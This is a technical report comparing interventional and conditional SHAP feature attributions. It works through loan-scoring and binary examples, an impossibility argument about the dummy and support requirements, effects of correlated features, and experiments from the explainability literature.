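# Interventional and conditional SHAP: why feature attributions cannot respect both the data manifold and intervention

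## How SHAP divides a prediction, and the problem of absent features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. For a given input, a SHAP method assigns each feature a number representing how much it contributed to the model's output. This list of numbers is called a feature attribution.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on their income and debt. The average applicant scores 25, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 40. One applicant scores 35 and is refused. Her score is 10 points above the average, and an attribution divides those 10 points into a part for income and a part for debt. She may want to know whether her debt held her back, and the bank may want to check that the model uses debt sensibly.

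In a linear model, the coefficients largely show how much each feature contributes to a prediction, although the obvious score, coefficient times feature value, implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. A tree ensemble or a neural network has no such coefficients. SHAP instead divides the prediction among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory. When features are correlated, the numbers this rule takes as input depend on a choice that the rule does not specify.

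### Sharing credit among players

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered a set N of d players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of them. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, picture a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. What one employee adds depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution lets the players arrive one at a time, records the change in v at each arrival, and averages over all d! possible orders:

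$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before i in the ordering π. A particular set S comes before i, with everyone else after, in |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! of the orderings, so grouping equal terms gives the form that most papers print:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

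In SHAP the players are features. A coalition S is the set of features treated as known, with the rest treated as absent, and the value function v(S) is the model output assigned to S. Suppose that for the refused applicant v is 25 with nothing known, 39 with only income known, 27 with only debt known, and 35 with both known. If income is added first, it raises the output by 14, and debt then lowers it by 4. If debt is added first, it raises the output by 2, and income then raises it by 8. SHAP averages each feature's contributions over the two orders, so income's attribution is (14 + 8)/2 = 11 and debt's is (−4 + 2)/2 = −1.

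Four properties characterise the rule:

- Efficiency: the values sum to v(N) − v(∅), here 35 − 25 = 10.
- Dummy: a player whose arrival never changes v, whichever coalition it joins, receives zero.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two games, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

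No other rule has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, using simple games whose value is 1 when a coalition contains some fixed set T and 0 otherwise. The dummy property gives players outside T nothing, and symmetry and efficiency give each player in T 1/|T|. Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines each player's share. For the applicant, subtracting 25 from every value leaves 14 times the game for {income}, plus 2 times the game for {debt}, minus 6 times the game for the pair. Income gets 14 − 3 = 11 and debt gets 2 − 3 = −1, as before.

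*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, derives the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. The main addition is consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition.

All of these are properties of v, which is a function of sets of features, whereas the model f is a function of feature values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) stress in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a guarantee about v need not hold for f. A feature may be irrelevant to f, in the sense that changing its value never changes the output, and still change v when it joins a coalition. Giving such a feature zero attribution is therefore a separate requirement, which this report calls the dummy requirement and some authors call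 sensitivity. Whether an attribution meets it depends on how v is built from f.

### From a model to a game

The full and empty coalitions are easy to value. When every feature is known, v(N) is the prediction f(x), and when none is known, v(∅) is usually set to the average output E[f(X)] over the data. Coalitions in between are harder because a trained model takes a complete row of inputs, and "income 60, debt unknown" is not a complete row. Most software would return an error or fill the blank with a default that wasn't chosen for explanation. Fixing income at 60 leaves a range of outputs, one for every possible debt. To get a single number, one must either pick a debt or choose weights and average over debts.

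Some early methods instead trained a separate model for each subset of features. The resulting attributions describe a collection of other models, so they are a poor explanation of the model that refused the loan.

Suppose the bank's model is simply income minus debt, both in thousands, and its data consist of ten applicants:

| Number of applicants | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
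| 1 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 | 25 | 35 |

The refused applicant earns 60 and owes 25. Income and debt are positively correlated in these data, perhaps because lenders have let people who earn more borrow more.

What is v({income})? One answer takes the debts of all ten applicants, combines each with an income of 60, and averages the scores. Half the debts are 5 and half are 25, so the average is 45. This is the interventional value function. Writing $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the absent features,

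$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

where the absent features follow their own joint distribution regardless of $x_S$. In practice one replaces the expectation by an average over a sample of real rows, the background data. The absent features keep whatever correlations they have with one another, because each row supplies all of them together. Only the link between known and absent features is cut.

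The other answer takes debts only from the five applicants who really earn 60. Four of those owe 25 and one owes 5, and the average score is 39. This is the conditional value function:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here the absent features follow their distribution given the known ones.

For debt alone, the interventional value is 15 and the conditional value is 27. The worked game above was the conditional one, which gave 11 for income and −1 for debt. The interventional game has the values 25, 45, 15 and 35, and the same formula gives 20 for income and −10 for debt. Both pairs sum to 10 because the two value functions agree on the empty and the full coalition, so efficiency can't be used to choose between them. But −1 and −10 would mean very different things to the applicant. Owing 25 when the average debt is 15 does lower her score by 10, but in the conditional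 game a high debt is also evidence of a high income, which nearly cancels that reduction.

A third option avoids distributions by choosing one fixed baseline input b and giving every absent feature its value there, so that $v_b(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$. The attributions then sum to f(x) − f(b). Chen, Covert and colleagues note that averaging these attributions, with each row of the background data as the baseline in turn, gives the interventional attribution. Attributions from a single baseline are easy to compute, but the choice of baseline is hard to justify and can change the result. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature one half, while the baseline (1, 0) gives the second feature 1 and the first 0. The way a feature is coded can also change its attribution. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a linear model takes gender as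 an input and the baseline is all zeros. Being male receives an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, and −10 if it is coded as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

### Observing a value and setting it

The conditional value function corresponds to learning a feature's value. Learning that an applicant earns 60, for example, is a reason to expect a higher debt. The interventional value function corresponds to typing the value into the bank's form, where entering 60 as the income does not change the debt field.

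Judea Pearl's theory of causality has a notation for this difference. $E[Y\mid X_1=x_1]$ is the average of Y among cases where one observes that $X_1$ equals $x_1$, and $E[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]$ is the average of Y when someone sets $X_1$ to $x_1$ from outside. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, apply the do-operator to the model's inputs. They separate the true features of a person from the numbers that enter the algorithm, which normally coincide but need not. Setting one of those numbers leaves the rest of the input as it was, so the absent entries keep their ordinary joint distribution, and

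$$E\left[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right] = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

where Y is the model's output. This is exactly the interventional value function. The derivation needs no knowledge of how income and debt influence each other in the world, because the only causal relation it uses is the one from inputs to output inside the computer. Raising the applicant's actual income is another kind of intervention, and it might well change her debt too.

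Setting entries freely can mean evaluating the model on people who cannot exist. If lenders never allowed anyone to owe more than they earn, the applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 25 would disappear from the table, but the interventional calculation of v({debt}) would still pair a debt of 25 with incomes of 20 from other rows. Such inputs lie off the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie. Formally, the term means the support of the data distribution, but in practice it usually means a region of high density. Evaluating a model on inputs unlike any it was trained on is extrapolation. This does no harm with a formula as simple as income minus debt, but a flexible model may return almost anything on such inputs. The problem is easier to see in images. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows a handwritten digit with some pixels kept and the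 rest taken from other images, and the spliced pictures do not look like digits.

None of this matters when the features are independent. If $X_{\bar S}$ is independent of $X_S$, then $p(u\mid x_S) = p(u)$ for every value u of the absent features, and

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \int f(x_S,u)\,p(u\mid x_S)\,du = \int f(x_S,u)\,p(u)\,du = v_{\text{int}}(S)$$

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) apply interventional and conditional SHAP to the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with independent normal features of mean zero. Both methods give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions agree only under mutual independence. That is right if they must agree for every model, but for a constant model they agree however strongly the features depend on each other.

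Even when features are independent, the game v can lack a symmetry that the model f has. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is $x_1 + x_2$, each feature is independently 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). Suppose the first feature equals 2 half of the time and the second 90 per cent of the time. The first then receives 0.5 and the second 0.1, although f treats them identically and their values are equal. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output, and that SHAP still satisfies symmetry for the game, in which the two features are not interchangeable. The reply seems right for anyone who wants to explain a deviation from the average. It also means that "SHAP satisfies symmetry" does not guarantee equal attributions for features that have equal values and that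 the model treats identically.

### How one name came to cover two quantities

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in 2017 as the Shapley values of the conditional expectation of the model's output. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, they simplified the computation in two steps. They first assumed that features are independent, which let them replace the conditional expectation with the marginal one, $E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. They then also assumed that the model is linear, which let them replace the average over absent features with a single evaluation at their means. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose estimator, relied on these simplifications. The usual computation therefore matches the definition only where the independence assumption holds.

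Whether that is a defect depends on which of the two is the goal. If the goal is the conditional expectation, a better estimate of it improves SHAP, and several later methods try to provide one. Janzing and colleagues argue instead that the approximation was conceptually right from the start, and that bringing it closer to the definition makes the explanation worse. The disagreement continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and sets the marginal one aside, while Sarpong and Commey describe Kernel SHAP as interventional by default.

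The vocabulary is worse than the mathematics. From here on the terms have these meanings:

| Term | v(S) | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional attribution | $E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | marginal, random-baseline, off-manifold |
| Conditional attribution | $E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | observational, conditional-expectation, on-manifold |
| Baseline attribution | $f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ | single-reference |

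"Interventional" is the most confusing of these words because it doesn't specify what the intervention acts on. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, use it for any value function built with the do-operator and treat the marginal version as a special case. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional baseline" for a baseline that follows the causal structure of the data, and calls the marginal version a "random baseline". Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reserve "causal" for attributions that include the effects of real-world features on one another, as this report does. Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer "marginal" in their 2022 survey to avoid the ambiguity.

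That word also has two meanings. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes Kernel SHAP, which draws the absent features jointly, from Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method that draws each one separately from its own distribution. With only income and debt, the two methods do not differ. If the bank also recorded savings, Quantitative Input Influence would break the link between debt and savings even when both were absent.

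"On-manifold" often means conditional, but Taufiq and colleagues apply it to every value function that does not depend on the model's behaviour outside the data distribution. Conditional expectations are only one way to achieve this. Some texts also swap the interventional and observational labels. In 2020, Chen and colleagues listed Sundararajan and Najmi among the supporters of the interventional approach, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites the same work for the observational one. Anyone judging a reported SHAP value should check the formula for v(S), or the line of code that fills in the absent features, before trusting the method's name.

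## Working out both attributions by hand, and why no method meets both demands

The smallest example that separates the two attributions comes from Janzing and colleagues. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so the only inputs that ever occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The model returns its first input, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the features. The coalition values are:

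| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for $X_2$ alone differs. The interventional calculation keeps $x_2=1$ and draws $X_1$ from its ordinary distribution, so it averages f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1. In the conditional calculation, knowing that $X_2=1$ settles that $X_1=1$ too. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders of arrival gives, for interventional SHAP,

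$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-\tfrac12)\right]=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left[(\tfrac12-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\right]=0$$

and for conditional SHAP

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\right]=\tfrac14,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\right]=\tfrac14$$

Both results are open to objection. Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to $X_2$, although deleting $X_2$ from the formula would not change any output. Interventional SHAP depends on the model's output at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. Suppose another model matches f at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but returns c at (1, 0) and d at (0, 1). Its interventional attributions at (1, 1) are 1/4 + (c − d)/4 and 1/4 − (c − d)/4. With c = 101 and d = 1, they are 25.25 and −24.75, even though the model's output on real data is always 0 or 1.

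### Three requirements that no method can combine

Janzing and colleagues use the example to argue against conditional expectations. Adding a second model to it shows that no attribution method, whether or not it uses Shapley values, can avoid both objections. The proof uses efficiency (the attributions at x sum to f(x) − E[f(X)]), the dummy requirement, and the support requirement, under which two models that agree on every input that can occur receive the same attributions at those inputs.

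The support requirement has a practical motive. If a bank switched to a new model that gave every possible applicant the same score as before, an applicant whose explanation changed would have reason to ask why.

Now let $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$. Since the features are always equal, f and g agree on every input that can occur. Let $\phi_i(f)$ be the attribution of feature i under f at (1, 1).

1. By the dummy requirement, $\phi_2(f)=0$ and $\phi_1(g)=0$.
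2. By the support requirement, $\phi_1(f)=\phi_1(g)=0$.
3. Both attributions under f are therefore zero, so they sum to 0. Efficiency requires a sum of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which is a contradiction.

The proof doesn't use coalitions or orderings, so it applies to any method that outputs one number per feature. It also holds if efficiency is weakened to require only that at least one attribution is nonzero when the output differs from its average.

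The same argument applies beyond exact duplicates, whenever two separate groups of features carry the same information. A common case is a category coded as several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is 1. If $x_1$ indicates "married" and $x_2,\dots,x_k$ indicate the other marital statuses, then $x_1$ and $1-x_2-\dots-x_k$ are equal for every real person. A model that returns $x_1$ and a model that returns the other expression share no features, so the dummy and support requirements together again make every attribution zero.

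Restricting the dummy requirement to possible inputs makes the conflict among the three requirements worse. Sundararajan and Najmi call a feature a dummy when changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. Their definition covers impossible combinations, which are the only ones that distinguish f from g in the binary example. If it covered only possible inputs, both features would count as dummies under both models, because no two possible inputs differ in one feature alone. The dummy requirement would then contradict efficiency even without the support requirement.

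A method can therefore meet at most one of the two requirements. Interventional SHAP meets the dummy requirement and gives (1/2, 0) under f and (0, 1/2) under g. A user can tell from these attributions which input the code reads, but they change when one model replaces the other, even though no prediction changes. Conditional SHAP meets the support requirement and gives (1/4, 1/4) under both models, so a user cannot tell from the attributions which model is running.

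Giving up efficiency is less common. One method that does so credits each feature only with what it adds when all the others are already known:

$$\psi_i = f(x)-E\left[f(X)\mid X_{N\setminus\{i\}}=x_{N\setminus\{i\}}\right]$$

This method satisfies both the dummy and the support requirements, but it gives zero to both features in the binary example, as the proof shows it must. For the refused loan applicant, it gives income 35 − 27 = 8 points and debt 35 − 39 = −4 points. These sum to 4, although her score is 10 points above the average. The missing 6 points come from information that income and debt share, which this method credits to neither feature.

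Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe a different form of the same dilemma in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. They write that on-manifold value functions violate natural axioms, while off-manifold ones evaluate the model on inputs outside its training distribution. They propose a value function meant to respect both the model and the data. By the proof above, it must give up at least one of the three requirements, and they say that it fails the axioms of Sundararajan and Najmi but satisfies a new set. Other impossibility theorems address different questions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is about rankings of features across retrained models, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) is about what one can infer about a model's behaviour from its attributions.

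### Strong but imperfect correlation

Most correlated features are not copies of each other. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal with correlation r, and let the model be $f=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$. Knowing $x_1$, the best guess for $X_2$ is $rx_1$, and the other way round. The conditional coalition values are therefore

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=b_1x_1+rb_2x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=b_2x_2+rb_1x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$$

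Substituting these into $\phi_1=\tfrac12[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)+v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})]$ gives

$$\phi_1=b_1x_1+\tfrac r2\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2),\qquad \phi_2=b_2x_2+\tfrac r2\,(b_1x_2-b_2x_1)$$

The interventional attributions are $b_1x_1$ and $b_2x_2$. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states that, for any linear model, each interventional attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The conditional attributions are the same except that a net amount $\tfrac r2(b_2x_1-b_1x_2)$ moves from feature 2 to feature 1. Half of what $x_1$ predicts about the second term moves to feature 1, and half of what $x_2$ predicts about the first term moves to feature 2.

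For the model $x_1$ with r = 0.9 and input (2, 1.6), interventional SHAP gives attributions of (2, 0). Conditional SHAP gives 2 − 0.45 × 1.6 = 1.28 to $x_1$ and 0.45 × 1.6 = 0.72 to $x_2$, so more than a third of the credit goes to a feature the model does not use. At the input (0.9, 2), the conditional attributions are 0 and 0.9, so the unused feature gets all the credit.

Conditional SHAP can rank the unused feature first. For the model $x_1$ with positive r, the formula implies that $|\phi_2|$ exceeds $|\phi_1|$ exactly when $x_1$ lies between 0 and $rx_2$, that is, between its mean and the value that $x_2$ predicts for it. For normal features this happens with probability arcsin(r)/π, which is 32 per cent when r = 0.85. Taufiq and colleagues ran this case with r = 0.85 on 500 points, and conditional SHAP put the unused feature first for more than 30 per cent of them. They used the exact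 conditional distributions, so estimation error cannot be the cause.

The same pattern holds with more than two features. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), when a feature has a coefficient of zero in a linear model, its interventional attribution is also zero, but its conditional attribution is not, unless the feature is independent of the others.

Janzing and colleagues support their case for interventional SHAP with simulations on linear models. They compare each attribution with $b_i(x_i-E[X_i])$, and the interventional values come much closer to it on both simulated normal data and smartphone sensor data. This is weak evidence about which attribution is right, because the target is the formula for the interventional attribution. Someone who wants to credit $x_2$ for what it reveals about $x_1$ would reject both the target and the conclusion.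 The simulations do show that conditional SHAP departs from the coefficients by a large amount.

The formula also shows what happens to the conflict proof when the correlation is imperfect. If r lies strictly between −1 and 1, every pair of values is possible. Two continuous models that agree on every possible input are then the same function, so the support requirement demands nothing, and interventional SHAP satisfies all three requirements. Strictly speaking the contradiction has disappeared. But consider $x_1$ and $x_2$ as two rival models at r = 0.99. Their mean squared difference on the data is

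$$E[(X_1-X_2)^2]=2(1-r)=0.02$$

and anyone comparing their predictions would find them nearly interchangeable. The dummy requirement and efficiency still force the attributions $(x_1,0)$ for one model and $(0,x_2)$ for the other. The squared distance between these is $x_1^2+x_2^2$, which averages 2 at every correlation. For conditional SHAP, the formula gives an average of $2(1-r)(1-r^2/2)$.

| r | Mean squared distance between the models | Between attributions that meet dummy and efficiency | Between conditional attributions | Inputs where conditional SHAP ranks the unused feature first |
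|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.875 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.119 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.010 | 45% |

So as r approaches 1, the problem becomes instability rather than contradiction. An attribution that satisfies the dummy requirement and efficiency can change completely between two models whose predictions are nearly identical on the data. Conditional attributions converge as the models' predictions converge, but the unused feature then ranks first for almost half of all inputs.

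*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves this contrast for Shapley values and similar averages of marginal contributions. It measures the distance between two models by the root mean square of their difference over the data, and the distance between two attributions in the same way. For Shapley values, the conditional attributions of two models are never further apart than the models themselves. Interventional attributions have no such guarantee when features are dependent. If the interventional method combines feature values that never occur together, two models can be identical on the data and receive different attributions. Even when every combination is possible, the distance between attributions can be arbitrarily large relative to the distance between models.

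The theorem's condition for this second kind of failure depends on how often a combination of values occurs in the data relative to how often it would occur if the features were independent. For normal features, the condition holds at every correlation except zero. For example, as t grows, the combination of $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ below −t becomes ever rarer in the data relative to its frequency under independence, so a model can produce extreme outputs there while adding little to its average error. This doesn't make interventional SHAP unusable at a correlation of 0.1, since the model would need enormous outputs in a very rare region. For linear models with positively correlated features, the squared distance between attributions is at most 1/(1 − r) times the squared distance between the models. This factor is about 1.1 at r = 0.1 and 100 at r = 0.99.

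Miroshnikov and colleagues also give an example in which attributions grow while the outputs shrink. Two features are noisy copies of the same standard normal variable, with independent noise of standard deviation δ, and the model is $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{\delta}$, so the effect strengthens as δ shrinks. With δ = 0.01, the model is $10(x_1-x_2)$ and its output is typically about 0.14. The interventional attributions are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, typically about 10 in size with opposite signs. They correctly describe what would happen if one input moved and the other stayed fixed, but in real data the two inputs almost always move together. Large attributions of opposite sign on two nearly identical features should therefore make a reader suspect such a cancellation.

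The same problem can arise in nonlinear models. Taufiq and colleagues took the model $x_1$ with r = 0.85 and added $5x_2$ to its output only outside a region that held 99.9 per cent of the data. The test error stayed at zero, but interventional SHAP now ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the points. It had never done so for the original model.

### Why the Shapley axioms do not settle the matter

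Shapley values give zero to every dummy player, meaning one that never changes v, but a feature that f ignores can still change v. Janzing and colleagues show this with the binary example. In the conditional game, learning $X_2$ alone raises v from 1/2 to 1, so $X_2$ is not a dummy player even though f ignores it. In an interventional game, a feature that f ignores is always a dummy player.

Readers can easily mistake a guarantee about the game for one about the model. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, build the game from conditional expectations and write that its Shapley values ensure that "explanations satisfy the same fairness and consistency principles" as in the original theory. This is true of the game, but it does not mean that a feature the model doesn't use gets zero attribution.

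Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restate the usual properties for f and test conditional SHAP against them. They fitted a linear model to data from 442 diabetes patients, using only three of ten features, and conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. The sizes of these attributions are unreliable because the conditional averages were estimated from patients whose feature values matched exactly, which works poorly with continuous measurements. Their concern about fairness does not depend on that experiment. A developer might remove a sensitive feature from a model and still see it credited in the explanation, which could lead a reader to conclude that the model uses it. Yeh and colleagues point out that other researchers see crediting unused features as an advantage.

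Sundararajan and Najmi also consider demand monotonicity. If raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it in the input under explanation should not lower its attribution. Their example is the model 100x + y with three equally likely inputs (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional attributions of y work out as follows:

| Input (x, y) | Output | v({x}) | v({y}) | Conditional attribution of y |
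|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 100.5 | 100 | 16.1 |
| (1, 1) | 101 | 100.5 | 51 | −7.9 |

Raising y from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 but lowers y's conditional attribution by 24. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, and x has a far larger coefficient, so observing y = 0 raises the expected output. The interventional attribution of y rises by 1, from −2/3 to 1/3, matching the change in output. A developer who plotted conditional attributions against y to find the direction of its effect would get the sign wrong.

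Their claim that conditional SHAP also violates linearity is less convincing. In their example, the input (5, 5) is extremely rare, and in all other cases x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 equally often. They treat y² and x as models with one feature each, so y receives 25 − 2.5 = 22.5 under y² and nothing under x. For the sum of the models, y receives 13.25 instead of 22.5. But if both models take both features as inputs, y receives 11.25 under y² and 2 under x, which add up to 13.25. Conditional expectations are linear in the model, and so are the attributions, as long as the list of features stays the same. The list matters because adding a column that the model does not use cuts y's attribution under y² from 22.5 to 11.25.

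Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, up to technical conditions, only one method of attributing from a single baseline combines linearity, the dummy requirement, demand monotonicity, a form of symmetry, and invariance to changes of unit such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. Interventional SHAP averages this method's attributions over baselines and keeps most of these properties. The theorem does not conflict with the impossibility proof, because it does not include the support requirement. In the binary example with baseline (0, 0), the method gives (1, 0) under f and (0, 1) under g, although the two models agree on all real data.

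They also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness argument, which leaves symmetry out of its list of properties. A rule that always adds the features in the same order and credits each with the change it causes has every property on that list, but it is not the Shapley value. When a model multiplies three inputs that all equal 1 but are each rarely 1 in the data, this rule gives almost all the credit to the feature added last, whereas Shapley values give each feature a third.

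### The dispute over symmetry

Symmetry for f has to be stated more carefully than the dummy requirement. The disputed example is the sum $x_1+x_2$ of two independent features at the input (2, 2). If the first feature equals 2 with probability p, the second equals 2 with probability q, and each otherwise equals 1, their attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the attributions are unequal when p and q differ, while Janzing and colleagues defend this result.

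Sundararajan and Najmi's definition for a single baseline requires equal attributions only if the two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline. For averages over many baselines, they add that the distribution must be symmetric in the two features. The distribution in the disputed example is not symmetric, so under their condition there was no reason to expect equal attributions. Taufiq and colleagues state the property with no condition on the distribution, so neither interventional nor conditional SHAP can meet it.

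No method can meet that version while keeping linearity, the dummy requirement and efficiency relative to the average output. If the model is $x_1$ alone, the second feature is a dummy, so the first must receive the whole difference from the average, 2 − (1 + p) = 1 − p. Similarly, if the model is $x_2$ alone, the second feature receives 1 − q and the first receives nothing. By linearity, the sum of the two models has attributions 1 − p and 1 − q, which are unequal unless p = q. The case p = 1 also supports Janzing and colleagues, because the first feature is then 2 for everyone, and an equal split would give it half the credit for a deviation from the average that it cannot have caused. Since the features in the example are independent, interventional and conditional SHAP give the same attributions, so the dispute is no reason to prefer either.

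## Deciding which question the explanation must answer

The refused applicant could be asking how the bank's model uses the number in the debt field, or what her debt indicates about her score. Interventional SHAP suits the first kind of question, and conditional SHAP suits the second. No method can meet both the dummy and the support requirement while keeping efficiency, so whoever produces an explanation has to decide which question it should answer.

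Shapley values rarely answer either question directly. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the effect of moving one input to a reference value is only one of the contributions a Shapley value averages. Debt's interventional attribution of −10 matches the effect of changing the debt field from the average to her value only because the model is additive.

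### Reasons for preferring one value function everywhere

Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional SHAP in general because they want to explain the algorithm, whose output depends only on its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a developer who removes a sensitive feature may still see it credited under conditional SHAP. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) adds the opposite danger, that conditional SHAP can make a biased model look less biased.

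In their example, a moving company scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features: whether they are male and whether they are good lifters. Women who are not good lifters make up 10 per cent of applicants, men who are not good lifters 40 per cent, and men who are good lifters 50 per cent. The model recommends every man and no woman. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1 and the average is 0.9, so there is 0.1 to divide between the two features. Interventional SHAP gives all of it to sex. Conditional SHAP gives 0.05 to each feature, because every good lifter in the data is male, so knowing that he lifts well is enough to determine the output. An auditor who read the conditional values as a description of the model would conclude that it weighs lifting as heavily as sex.

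Merrick and Taly also want the person asking to choose the reference inputs. The usual reference is the whole data set, so the attributions explain why the score differs from the average. But the average can be an odd comparison, since it is 25 here and none of the ten loan applicants has that score. The refused applicant probably wants to know why she did worse than people who got a loan. Only one applicant got a loan, with an income of 60 and a debt of 5. With that applicant as the reference, the interventional attributions of her score are 0 for income and −20 for debt, whereas with all ten applicants as the reference, the interventional attributions of the same score are 20 for income and −10 for debt.

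The choice also matters on real data, though less. Merrick and Taly trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending site, and explained why it rejected a borrower with a high income. When they compared her with all applicants, her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of about 0.00. When they compared her only with accepted applicants, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11 respectively.

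Aas, Jullum and Løland, by contrast, prefer conditional attributions for risk management. As Sarpong and Commey summarise their argument, interventional SHAP evaluates the model at points that never occur in real data and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. Frye and colleagues also object to evaluating the model at impossible inputs. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional attributions, objects that the interventional value function ignores the dependence between known and absent features. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), interventional methods put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data.

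These objections matter to a reader who cares about the predictions and not the formula behind them, but a developer who maintains the formula needs to know which inputs it uses. I see no way to settle in general which reader's question the explanation should answer, and most attempts to do so assume one of these readers.

### Two experiments with different winners

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the application. They support this with one experiment in which interventional SHAP performs better and another in which conditional SHAP does.

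The first concerns credit risk. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict whether a borrower would default, using features such as age, number of open accounts and amount requested. For each applicant they computed both kinds of attribution and ranked the features by each. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each change. On this measure, the better explanation is the one whose ranking lowers the predicted risk faster. Interventional SHAP did much better, because conditional SHAP spreads credit to features that the model uses little or not at all, and changing those features barely moves the output.

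This result was almost inevitable, because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features. Setting a feature to its average therefore lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional attribution, and ranking features by this attribution gives the largest possible reduction at every step. The experiment illustrates what interventional attributions measure, but it gives no independent evidence that applicants would find them more useful. An applicant also cannot set her age to the average, and a real change in one feature may alter others. Whether attributions can guide people towards a better outcome is a separate problem, known as recourse.

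Chen and colleagues' second experiment was based on biology, where researchers often fit a model to gene activity to find which genes matter for an outcome such as drug response. They took real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and restricted them to 1,000 genes. They simulated the drug response so that they would know which genes determined it, summing the expression levels of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding normally distributed noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions over many samples.

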